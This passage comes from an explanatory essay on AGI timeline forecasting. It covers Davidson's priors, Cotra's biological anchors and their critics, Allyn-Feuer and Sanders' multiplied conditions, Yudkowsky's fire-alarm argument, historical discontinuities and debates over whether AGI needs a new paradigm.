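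The estimate can also depend on when the count starts. People have always wanted to automate their work, so one could argue that the search for AGI began with the first societies. Starting the count in 5000 BC lowers Davidson's estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. However, there was very little technological progress in a Bronze Age year. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%.

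### What counts as a try

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI grows by 11% a year, about as fast as the number of peer-reviewed AI papers was growing when Davidson wrote, it would multiply by 2.8 in ten years. The coming decade would then contain 1.8 times as much research as all the decades before it. If each researcher-year is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 12% when each calendar year is one trial.

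Davidson thought it more likely that each *percentage* increase in total research has an equal chance of success than that each researcher-year does, because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI requires, and later discoveries in a field tend to need more work. So he defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far. He then set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate, 4.3% a year, would get the same answer as before. AI research was growing much faster than that, so each year contained more trials, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

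Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to train an AI system. He assumed that a developer in 1956 would have spent one dollar on training. From then until 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, the largest amount of computation grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). He expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. The amount would then grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude if the largest training run cost $100 million, or by 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% in the cheaper scenario and 13% in the more expensive one.

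These settings included a guess that one doubling of total research is worth five doublings of computation. If the two are worth the same, the figures become 13% and 22%. Davidson's results for the different trials, all for AGI by 2036, were:

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
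| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The year 2000 appears because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then. Someone who thinks earlier researchers never had a real chance of building AGI would start the calculation in that year.

To combine the results, Davidson chose weights by intuition, giving 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% across plausible inputs, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

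Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures for the amount of AI research and computation, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. Now that some scholars say AGI has arrived, it could easily make the figures too low. The 8% works better as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at AI itself, than as a forecast.

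### Measuring the gap in computation

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue, had tried a more ambitious calculation for Open Philanthropy. She treated computation as the main bottleneck because it is easier to measure than intelligence. According to Epoch AI's guide to her method, this lets computation serve as a proxy for the distance to transformative AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. The method became known as biological anchors because she based her estimates of the required computation on biology. Cotra shared the work in 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its particular numbers were "very much in flux".

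Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated that matching the brain's performance would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. If AI could learn as efficiently as a child, training it would take roughly that much computation.

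At the other extreme, AI developers might have to repeat the evolutionary process that produced the brain. Davidson cites an estimate from Cotra's draft that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. The two figures differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's other estimates mostly fell in between and started from a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The computation needed to train such a network depends on the number of examples and on how long the system must act in each one before anyone can tell whether it did well (the horizon). An example takes one second of brain-scale computation if a second is enough, and about 30 million times as much if the system must learn to run a project for a year. Cotra calculated versions with short, medium and long horizons.

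According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the calculation used six biological frameworks to estimate how much computation developers would need with 2020 algorithms. Cotra weighted the six by plausibility and reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how much less computation they would need as algorithms improved. The forecast date is when developers can first afford the computation they need.

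Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the resulting chance of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own summary, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), rounded the median to 2050 and put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.

By the time of that update, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her estimate partly because she had set a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change under the headline *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 so that nobody would conclude they were safe until 2040. Cotra has since told Wiblin she expects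 that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task.

### Do brains tell us anything about AI?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His first example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010, and he expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

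Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but nothing for the other two. A civilisation that understood intelligence very well might build AGI with far less computation than a brain uses, while one that understood it badly might need far more. The brain shows how much computation evolution's methods needed, and Yudkowsky thinks we can infer almost nothing from this about how much engineers would need with different methods.

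Yudkowsky uses energy to illustrate the problem with brain comparisons. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because people know less about how either of them uses it.

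The analogy overlooks that AI systems have improved fairly predictably when developers trained them with more computation. Nobody has found a similar relationship with watts, apart from the effect of the computation that power makes possible. Computation is therefore a sensible thing to measure, but Yudkowsky's objection has more force against using the brain to estimate how much is needed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, already twenty times Davidson's figure for thirty years of human learning, the simplest biological benchmark.

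Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky defended a weaker use of the method. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew, and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it gives a rough limit on how long transformative AI will take. If developers could eventually afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, they would probably have transformative AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper method found first. On this reading, a new paradigm would bring AGI earlier than the model predicts, so the possibility of one doesn't undermine the limit.

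The limit holds only if brute force would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that progress from scaling up the exact GPT architecture with 2021 training methods would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since gone much further with large neural networks, which counts against his expectation. But they also added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so this wasn't quite the experiment he described.

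A reader of Cotra's draft defended it on other grounds, comparing it to a climate model because people who disagree can change the inputs. Someone who thinks training data is the limiting factor, for example, can raise the requirement and make it fall more slowly, to match the pace of data collection. This is an advantage over a bare opinion, since it shows people what they disagree about. But the model can accommodate almost any view, so the date it produces depends on who picks the inputs.

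### What the brain model got right and wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from building giant data centres, and with fairly accurate forecasts of spending and of the falling price of computation. Her large error was in forecasting how fast algorithms would improve.

For that input, Cotra had started from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on an image test. She wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any of the model's other main components.

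Drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox and data from Epoch AI, Alexander compares the model's figure for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, about 30%, with the real figure of about 200%. He thinks AlexNet was a misleading guide because matching it had become easy and left little room for improvement, while work at the frontier still had plenty.

The errors compound every year. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander says that effective compute in the model had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and fewer than 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's full model was more complicated than this calculation and gave a later date, but its results depend on the growth rate in much the same way. Crox put the corrected figures into a version of the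 model that Davidson had extended in 2023 to include AI speeding up research, and got 2030.

The same data change Davidson's earlier calculation. In his cheaper scenario, the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI's growth figure for physical computation alone, excluding better algorithms, also happens to be 3.6-fold a year, which would produce 2,200-fold growth in six years. Before the end of 2026, developers would then have made all the trials he expected by 2036, without reaching AGI on his definition, and would be making new ones more than twice as fast as he assumed. If that pace held for another decade, plain Laplace's rule would give about a 21% chance of AGI in those ten years, compared with 12% when each calendar year counts as one trial.

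Alexander finds it encouraging that one or two corrections make Cotra's model match current thinking. He also found that the choice of biological anchor mattered little. The extreme anchors cancelled out, and the anchor based on a brain-sized network learning tasks that last hours to days gave nearly the same date as the average of all the anchors.

A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, treats this cancellation as a warning sign. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AGI. The reply gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two effects cancelled out, a prime minister would question the rest of the forecast.

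The reply also explains when to trust rough estimates. If a calculation multiplies five guesses and each is typically off by a factor of two, some errors cancel, and the result is usually within a factor of five of the right answer. This doesn't hold if one of the guesses is about something irrelevant. Averaging several irrelevant guesses makes the answer look more stable without making it more accurate.

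People also disagree about whether the paradigm shifted in the way Yudkowsky expected. The LessWrong reply cites test-time compute as a change in scaling that Cotra's model left out. A commenter answered that longer reasoning gave a one-off gain of perhaps two years and soon becomes expensive, so training computation still matters more. Alexander also thinks the change was too small to explain the model's error.

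Much of this dispute is about whose forecast was right, which nobody can know yet. The LessWrong reply declares Yudkowsky the winner, and Alexander judges the corrected model a success, but both compare old forecasts with what people expect as of 2026. The clearer lesson is that a forecast should reflect the uncertainty in its inputs. Alexander notes that the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had warned that the model treated inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers when they should have been ranges. The model would have given early dates more weight if it had used a range wide enough to include the true rate.

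Newer models still include growth in effective compute but no longer use biological comparisons. The AI Futures Project, for example, sets the requirement using time horizons.

### Multiplying ten steps

Cotra's model assumes that once computation is affordable, everything else AGI requires will follow. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues instead that many separate things must go right. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10% and 45%. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at a pharmaceutical company.

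To meet their high threshold, AI had to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and be in use at scale by 2043. Superhuman AI that was too expensive to replace most workers would not count. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the ones above it had been met. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

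| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
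| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is 0.4%. Without wars, pandemics and the other disruptions, it would still be only 1.1%, because the first five conditions lower the probability far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expected stunning progress in AI by 2043, and they used the same framework to argue that transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

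The cost condition lowers the answer most, and it relies on another brain comparison. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's estimate. They gave an 80% chance that the computation AGI needs would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. They also expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. If Carlsmith's figure is closer to the truth, running AGI cheaply becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of that condition from 16% to 80% would multiply the final answer by five, to 2%. The lower figure should raise the answer further, since an AI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips and power stations.

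### Steps that rise and fall together

The chips and the running costs are examples of a general problem. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. But when success at one step makes success at the next more likely, and people estimate each step separately, the result is too low.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a project has five steps, and the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 25% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in gives each step a 60% chance, and multiplying 60% five times gives 8%. But the true chance that all five succeed is about 39%, nearly all of it from the easy world. Each success makes the easy world more likely, so the chance of success rises to about 80% for the second step, 90% for the third, and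 95% for the fourth and fifth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and answered that they had made their probabilities conditional. They assumed, for instance, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today. They also pointed out that success at the early steps makes some later ones *less* likely, because a government that sees a rival about to build AGI might go to war, and frightened workers might demand regulation.

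That answers the logical objection, but it is still hard to know whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted their numbers enough. To estimate the fifth condition, they had to assume that AGI algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and good robots already existed, and then ask only whether factories could meet demand. AI that capable could help design chips and plan factories. They considered this but expected the help to be modest, partly because the physics of semiconductors limits how efficient chips can become. A reader who expects much more help from AI would need to raise several of the ten numbers together.

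### Routes around a step

An estimate based on a chain of conditions is also wrong if one of the conditions is unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technology to a foggy forest with many paths, some of them blocked by boulders. Finding boulders on the known paths doesn't show that nobody can cross, because only one path has to be open. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this mistake by describing their steps in general terms meant to fit many kinds of AI.

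The second condition may still be too narrow. The reasoning behind it is that people take years to learn many skills, often from slow feedback, so AI would have to learn faster to master nearly all jobs by 2043. But software can be copied, so if one system took three years to learn a trade, every copy would have the skill the next day. Different systems could also learn different trades at the same time. Slow learning would still be an obstacle in jobs that change quickly or differ between workplaces, but that is a weaker requirement than the condition sets. Removing the condition would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 1%.

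The paper's threshold requires robots, but a forecast of when AI could do remote jobs should leave out that condition. A forecast of when AI will first be *able* to do the work should leave out the requirement to build enough chips for the whole economy. Dropping both conditions gives about 1.4%. People who quote the "less than 1%" as a forecast of AGI in general are often comparing it with forecasts of an easier target.

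### Why long chains give low answers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that "any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds." Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. For even odds, the steps must average about 93%. Many people hesitate to give an uncertain event more than 90%. This caution does little harm in a single estimate, but its effect compounds when ten are multiplied.

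The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. An analyst could treat war, pandemics and depressions as one condition, "no disaster", or split war into a dozen regional conflicts. This choice shouldn't change the total probability, because finer steps should get higher probabilities that multiply to the same result, but people rarely adjust enough. If someone splits a 90% step in two and gives each half 90%, the combined probability of that step falls to 81%.

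Davidson also tried a model with several steps and got a different result. His version made AGI very unlikely in the first few decades of research, but after that its yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from his single-step model. It made no assumption about how many steps researchers had already completed, so only one might have been left by 2020. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, assumed that all ten conditions were still open in 2023. How distant AGI looks in a model with several steps therefore depends heavily on how many have been completed, which nobody can measure without knowing the route.

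The same arithmetic can make AGI look close. For AGI not to arrive by 2043, every route to it must fail. Someone could list ten routes, such as larger language models, continual learning or an AI-designed successor, and give each a 90% chance of failing. If the routes were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all ten fail and a 65% chance that AGI arrives. This estimate has the same weakness but errs in the other direction, because a shortage of chips or a strict international ban could block many of the routes at once.

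## Historical precedents for unforeseen discoveries and for new methods maturing

Some forecasters study a few past inventions closely instead of averaging over many. They disagree about whether people near a discovery can tell that it is near, and about how long a new method takes to mature. The second question matters if AGI needs something beyond the current paradigm.

### The missing fire alarm

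In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room, then let in what looked like smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so in 98% of groups. The usual explanation is that everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm people.

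Yudkowsky began his 2017 essay on fire alarms and AGI with this experiment. He argued that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone has heard the alarm and nobody will look foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI. Whenever a machine does something impressive, observers can decide that the task was easier than they had thought. He considered that mostly the right conclusion when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. He also expected each breakthrough to leave researchers as unsure as before about how many more they needed.

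Yudkowsky claims that experts feel much the same when a technology is two years away as when it is fifty years away. In both cases, they can't see how to build it, and they judge its difficulty by their current tools, which soon improve. His rule of thumb was that one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that neural network researchers could do five years earlier. Much of his argument concerns when people feel free to act, which has no bearing on when AGI arrives.

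Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other suggested scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60%, and within a few months a new method had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky thought anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out lesser feats for two years. But he had asked for the easiest feat that was still out of reach, and someone can be unsure which feat that is and still be sure that a much harder one is out of reach.

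Katja Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms seldom work as Yudkowsky supposes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people up, or because some authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave. She expects concern about AI to grow like concern about most dangers, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, for example, started with a small group and led to the Asilomar conference. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*, found little evidence that people coordinate well before a danger arrives, and offered COVID-19 as a counterexample.

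Grace also disputes the part of Yudkowsky's argument that matters for forecasting. She thinks the evidence will keep changing until AGI arrives, so an attentive observer can learn from it. Events since 2017 partly support both of them. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has passed benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, and most observers did not conclude that AGI was imminent. But Yudkowsky also wrote that it might become socially acceptable to say AGI was ten years off only "very soon before the end". Respectable researchers have been saying so for several years, so either AGI is very close or people can read the signs earlier than he expected.

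### What the Wrights and Fermi knew

Yudkowsky's historical evidence comes mainly from flight and nuclear energy. He writes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. The story comes from Wilbur, who told it in a 1908 speech in France and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

The timing of Wilbur's forecast helps explain why it was wrong by a factor of 25. The brothers had just finished a disappointing season of glider trials, in which their wings produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and found better figures for the lift of different wing shapes. Their 1902 glider flew well, so within about a year of the forecast Wilbur had strong evidence against it.

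The second case is Enrico Fermi, who led the team that produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that such a reaction in uranium was impossible. This claim goes back to a recollection by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and took it much more seriously. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means they may die of it.

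The outcome does not show that Fermi reasoned badly, because an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. He was also waiting to learn one particular fact, whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others, and experiments in 1939 soon suggested that it does. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi estimated that useful nuclear energy was fifty years away, but admits that he no longer has the source.

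Yudkowsky's third example is that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933. Rutherford could not have meant fission, which was not discovered until December 1938. He was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, which used far more energy than it released, and he was right about that method. But he drew a conclusion about atomic energy in general from the only way he knew of getting it, so the example still illustrates Yudkowsky's point about tools.

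In both main cases, leading experts were badly wrong two or three years ahead, and the people doing the work found out before everyone else. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew what was coming three months before the reactor ran. Most of the world learned about nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. An outsider's inability to see a route to AGI is therefore weak evidence that no team has one.

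### Surprises chosen for being surprising

Yudkowsky picked flight and fission because they surprised people. A few examples chosen this way can't tell a forecaster how often a technology arrived within a few years of experts saying it was decades away. Estimating that frequency would also require counting projects such as fusion power, which experts have repeatedly placed decades away and which still has not arrived. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" about flight when it really was fifty years away.

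If experts always give the same estimate, it doesn't indicate whether a technology is near or far. Imagine a technology that takes fifty years to develop, with experts calling it fifty years away the whole time. Someone who hears this at a random moment in those fifty years has a 4% chance of being within two years of success. A forecaster who learns that the experts' estimates are uninformative should rely on other evidence, such as base rates and measured trends, and should not raise that figure for that reason alone.

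*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a more systematic search for sudden advances. Grace and her colleagues examined 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events were clearly jumps of more than 100 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 63 events that produced jumps of at least ten years, but for 48 of them the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump. The team had chosen trends where it suspected such a jump, so Grace treats that share as an upper limit for technology in general.

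Nuclear weapons are on the list of ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and in 1945 they jumped to about 4,500 times as powerful. However, Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The Wrights' first flight is not on the list because their aircraft could not go far and had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as a record-breaking ocean liner a few years later. The jump in transatlantic speed came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this did not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the 1,600 miles or so. Someone who tracked the range and speed of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming. AGI could also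 seem to arrive suddenly if steady improvement in some neglected ability, such as reliability over long jobs, lets AI take over whole occupations at once.

Even famous inventions often turn out to have been gradual advances. *Discontinuous progress in history* found no jump in syphilis treatment when penicillin arrived, and *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports the same for penicillin and the Haber process for making fertiliser. The 38 trends studied in *Discontinuous progress in history* included two from AI (chess and image recognition), and neither had a substantial jump.

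These results suggest that sudden jumps are uncommon but possible. They don't measure how often experts are surprised, since people can miss a smooth trend or foresee a jump. Fifteen of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be the start of a faster trend, which extrapolating from earlier progress could miss.

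### Can a new paradigm reach AGI in seven years?

AGI may need a different paradigm from the current one. In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the chance of AGI by 2032 was well below 0.1%. Bouchard thought that large language models would not lead to AGI, and that even if somebody soon discovered a better approach, it was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

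The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI, but objected to the seven years. In a reply, he argued that most people in 2018 would have called an accurate forecast of language models' progress absurd. OpenAI published its first GPT that year, when the approach consisted of little more than a paper or two and experts could not build an AI that passed a science test for 13-year-olds. Within seven years, the approach had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and its systems could pass doctoral exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

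Bouchard answered that this comparison did not help Byrnes much. If language models are not a path to AGI, their rise shows that an approach can make great progress in seven years, but not that it can reach AGI in that time. If they are a path, seven years had already passed without producing AGI, and people who expected it in another two to seven years were implying a total of 9 to 14. That total depends on the definition of AGI. The San Diego scholars who declared in February 2026 that AGI had arrived used a definition under which it took less than eight years from the first GPT.

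Bouchard also offered slower precedents, and the choice of endpoints makes an enormous difference:

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The first GPT, 2018 | The chatbots of 2025 | 7 |
| Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, 1970 | AlexNet's success at recognising images, 2012 | 42 |
| The first mathematical model of neural networks, 1943 | AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion, 2016 | 73 |

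Byrnes thinks the resources available today make the fast precedent more relevant. Developers in 2018 lacked today's computing power, software and experts in running huge training jobs, and a new approach could use all of them from the start. Another participant in the discussion answered that much of this infrastructure is tailored to current systems, so a different approach would run into its own bottlenecks. Bouchard added that unusual ideas attract little funding, so someone may already have published the crucial insight and then had to take a job working on something else.

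### Estimates from people with another plan

Two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, have published research programmes that do not depend on scaling up language models, and Bouchard cited their own estimates. Yann LeCun set out his programme in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In a 2024 interview he said that reaching human-level AI this way would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means 2034 at the earliest, at least 12 years after the paper.

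Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-wrote *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, also in 2022. In 2024 he gave a 25% chance that people would "understand intelligence" by 2030, eight years after the plan. It is unclear whether he meant that someone would have built AGI by then or only that researchers would know the principles.

Bouchard treats both numbers as goals more than forecasts. Sutton has said researchers should aim for 2030 knowing they will probably miss it, and LeCun has advised people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have the secret of AGI and promises it in ten years. But Sutton's estimate, even discounted, is hard to reconcile with "extremely unlikely" if understanding intelligence, in his sense, would quickly lead to building it. LeCun's estimate fits Bouchard's view much better.

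Byrnes made a different objection. He agreed that getting from the first obscure paper to superhuman AI takes much longer than seven years. But researchers have been working on little-known approaches for years or even decades, and one of them may already be well advanced. He is concerned with the shorter interval between an approach becoming impressive enough for outsiders to notice and superhuman AI, which he guesses would be zero to two years.

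So it is not enough for Bouchard to show that new paradigms usually take a long time. If there is a 20% chance that the right approach already exists, the chance that it matures in time must be below 0.5% to keep the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. Bouchard gave no number for this step and conceded that his judgement rested on intuition from watching the field. Byrnes said that a figure under 20% would not have prompted him to reply, although he would start near 50%. Byrnes has the easier task if he only wants to show that 0.1% is overconfident. To show that a new paradigm within seven years is *likely*, he would need evidence that some existing approach is close, and the rise of language models cannot provide that.

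### New paradigms on a schedule

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) responds to people who say that AGI is too far away to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that even if it does need one, that paradigm might come soon.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here the thing that lasts is the gap between one breakthrough and the next. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in that gap, and the last breakthrough came a years ago, the chance that the next comes within t years is

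t / (a + t).

This is nearly the same as Laplace's rule of succession. The chance reaches 25% when t is a third of a, and 50% when t equals a. Alexander gives these two figures for advances as large as the transformer (the network design behind language models) and modern deep learning. The table adds the 80% interval and an older landmark from his list, the multi-layer neural network.

| Size of the advance that AGI needs | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 80% interval |
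|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 1 to 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 2 to 144 years |
| Multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 7 to 531 years |

Alexander expects a new paradigm to arrive sooner than the formula predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will increasingly help them. He places LeCun's position near the first row, since LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning without language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Someone who suspects a deeper mistake would belong in the last row, where the 25% point falls in the 2040s.

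The formula estimates when the next big advance will come, but that advance may not be enough for AGI. On the sceptics' view, none of the six landmarks in Alexander's list led to AGI. Applying Laplace's rule to six failures gives the next landmark a 1 in 8 chance of being enough. The chance of another transformer-sized advance by the end of 2032 is 6/15, or 40%. If one in eight such advances is enough and half of those mature in time, the chance of AGI by this route is 2.5%. That is 25 times Bouchard's ceiling but well below Alexander's 25%. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it treats the landmarks as separate attempts when each one built on those before it.

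New methods also take time to mature. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of the delay to scaling up, and points out that companies now have the computing power to train a promising new system at full size almost immediately. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) doubted that development would go so smoothly, noting that the core of a modern language model is simple enough to explain in a thirty-page guide but took many years of research and development. If a new paradigm also needed five years, Alexander's first 25% point would move from 2029 to 2034.

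His boldest claim is that a new paradigm might hardly interrupt progress. Companies have little reason to look for one while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would continue from the same point at the same rate. AI has had much longer interruptions. Enthusiasm for expert systems, which are programs built on hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, and it took many years for another approach to attract comparable investment.

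New methods often start out worse than the mature ones they eventually replace. Aircraft took sixteen years after the Wrights' first flight to cross the Atlantic faster than ships. Today's AI companies have an advantage that aircraft builders lacked, because the data centres they built for language models could train many other kinds of system. That would help a new method mature sooner if it mainly needed computing power, but would help much less if researchers still had to work out how to make the method learn.

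## Arguments about whether current systems lack something essential

Whether AGI requires a new method depends on what current systems can't do, and why. Sceptics name several missing abilities. Some may be impossible to achieve with large neural networks, while others may be achievable with better engineering, or more data and computing power may make up for their absence. Three of the best-known sceptics have founded companies on the belief that something is missing: Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) and Richard Sutton (Oak Lab). They have a financial interest in being right, but so do the companies scaling up language models.

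### Learning that stops at release

A language model stops learning when its developer finishes training it. Its weights, the values that hold what it has learned, then stay the same however many people use it. Sutton sees this as a basic defect. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025) that learning means doing something, seeing what happens and adjusting, and that a language model doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens.

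Patel answered that models do adjust while they work. Partway through a maths problem, a model may write that its approach is wrong and start again with another. It can do this because everything it has written so far is part of its context, the text that the network takes in each time it produces another word. Agent software extends the idea by saving notes and putting them back into the context the next day. The notes change what goes into the network but leave the network itself as it was. How much that matters depends on what there is to learn:

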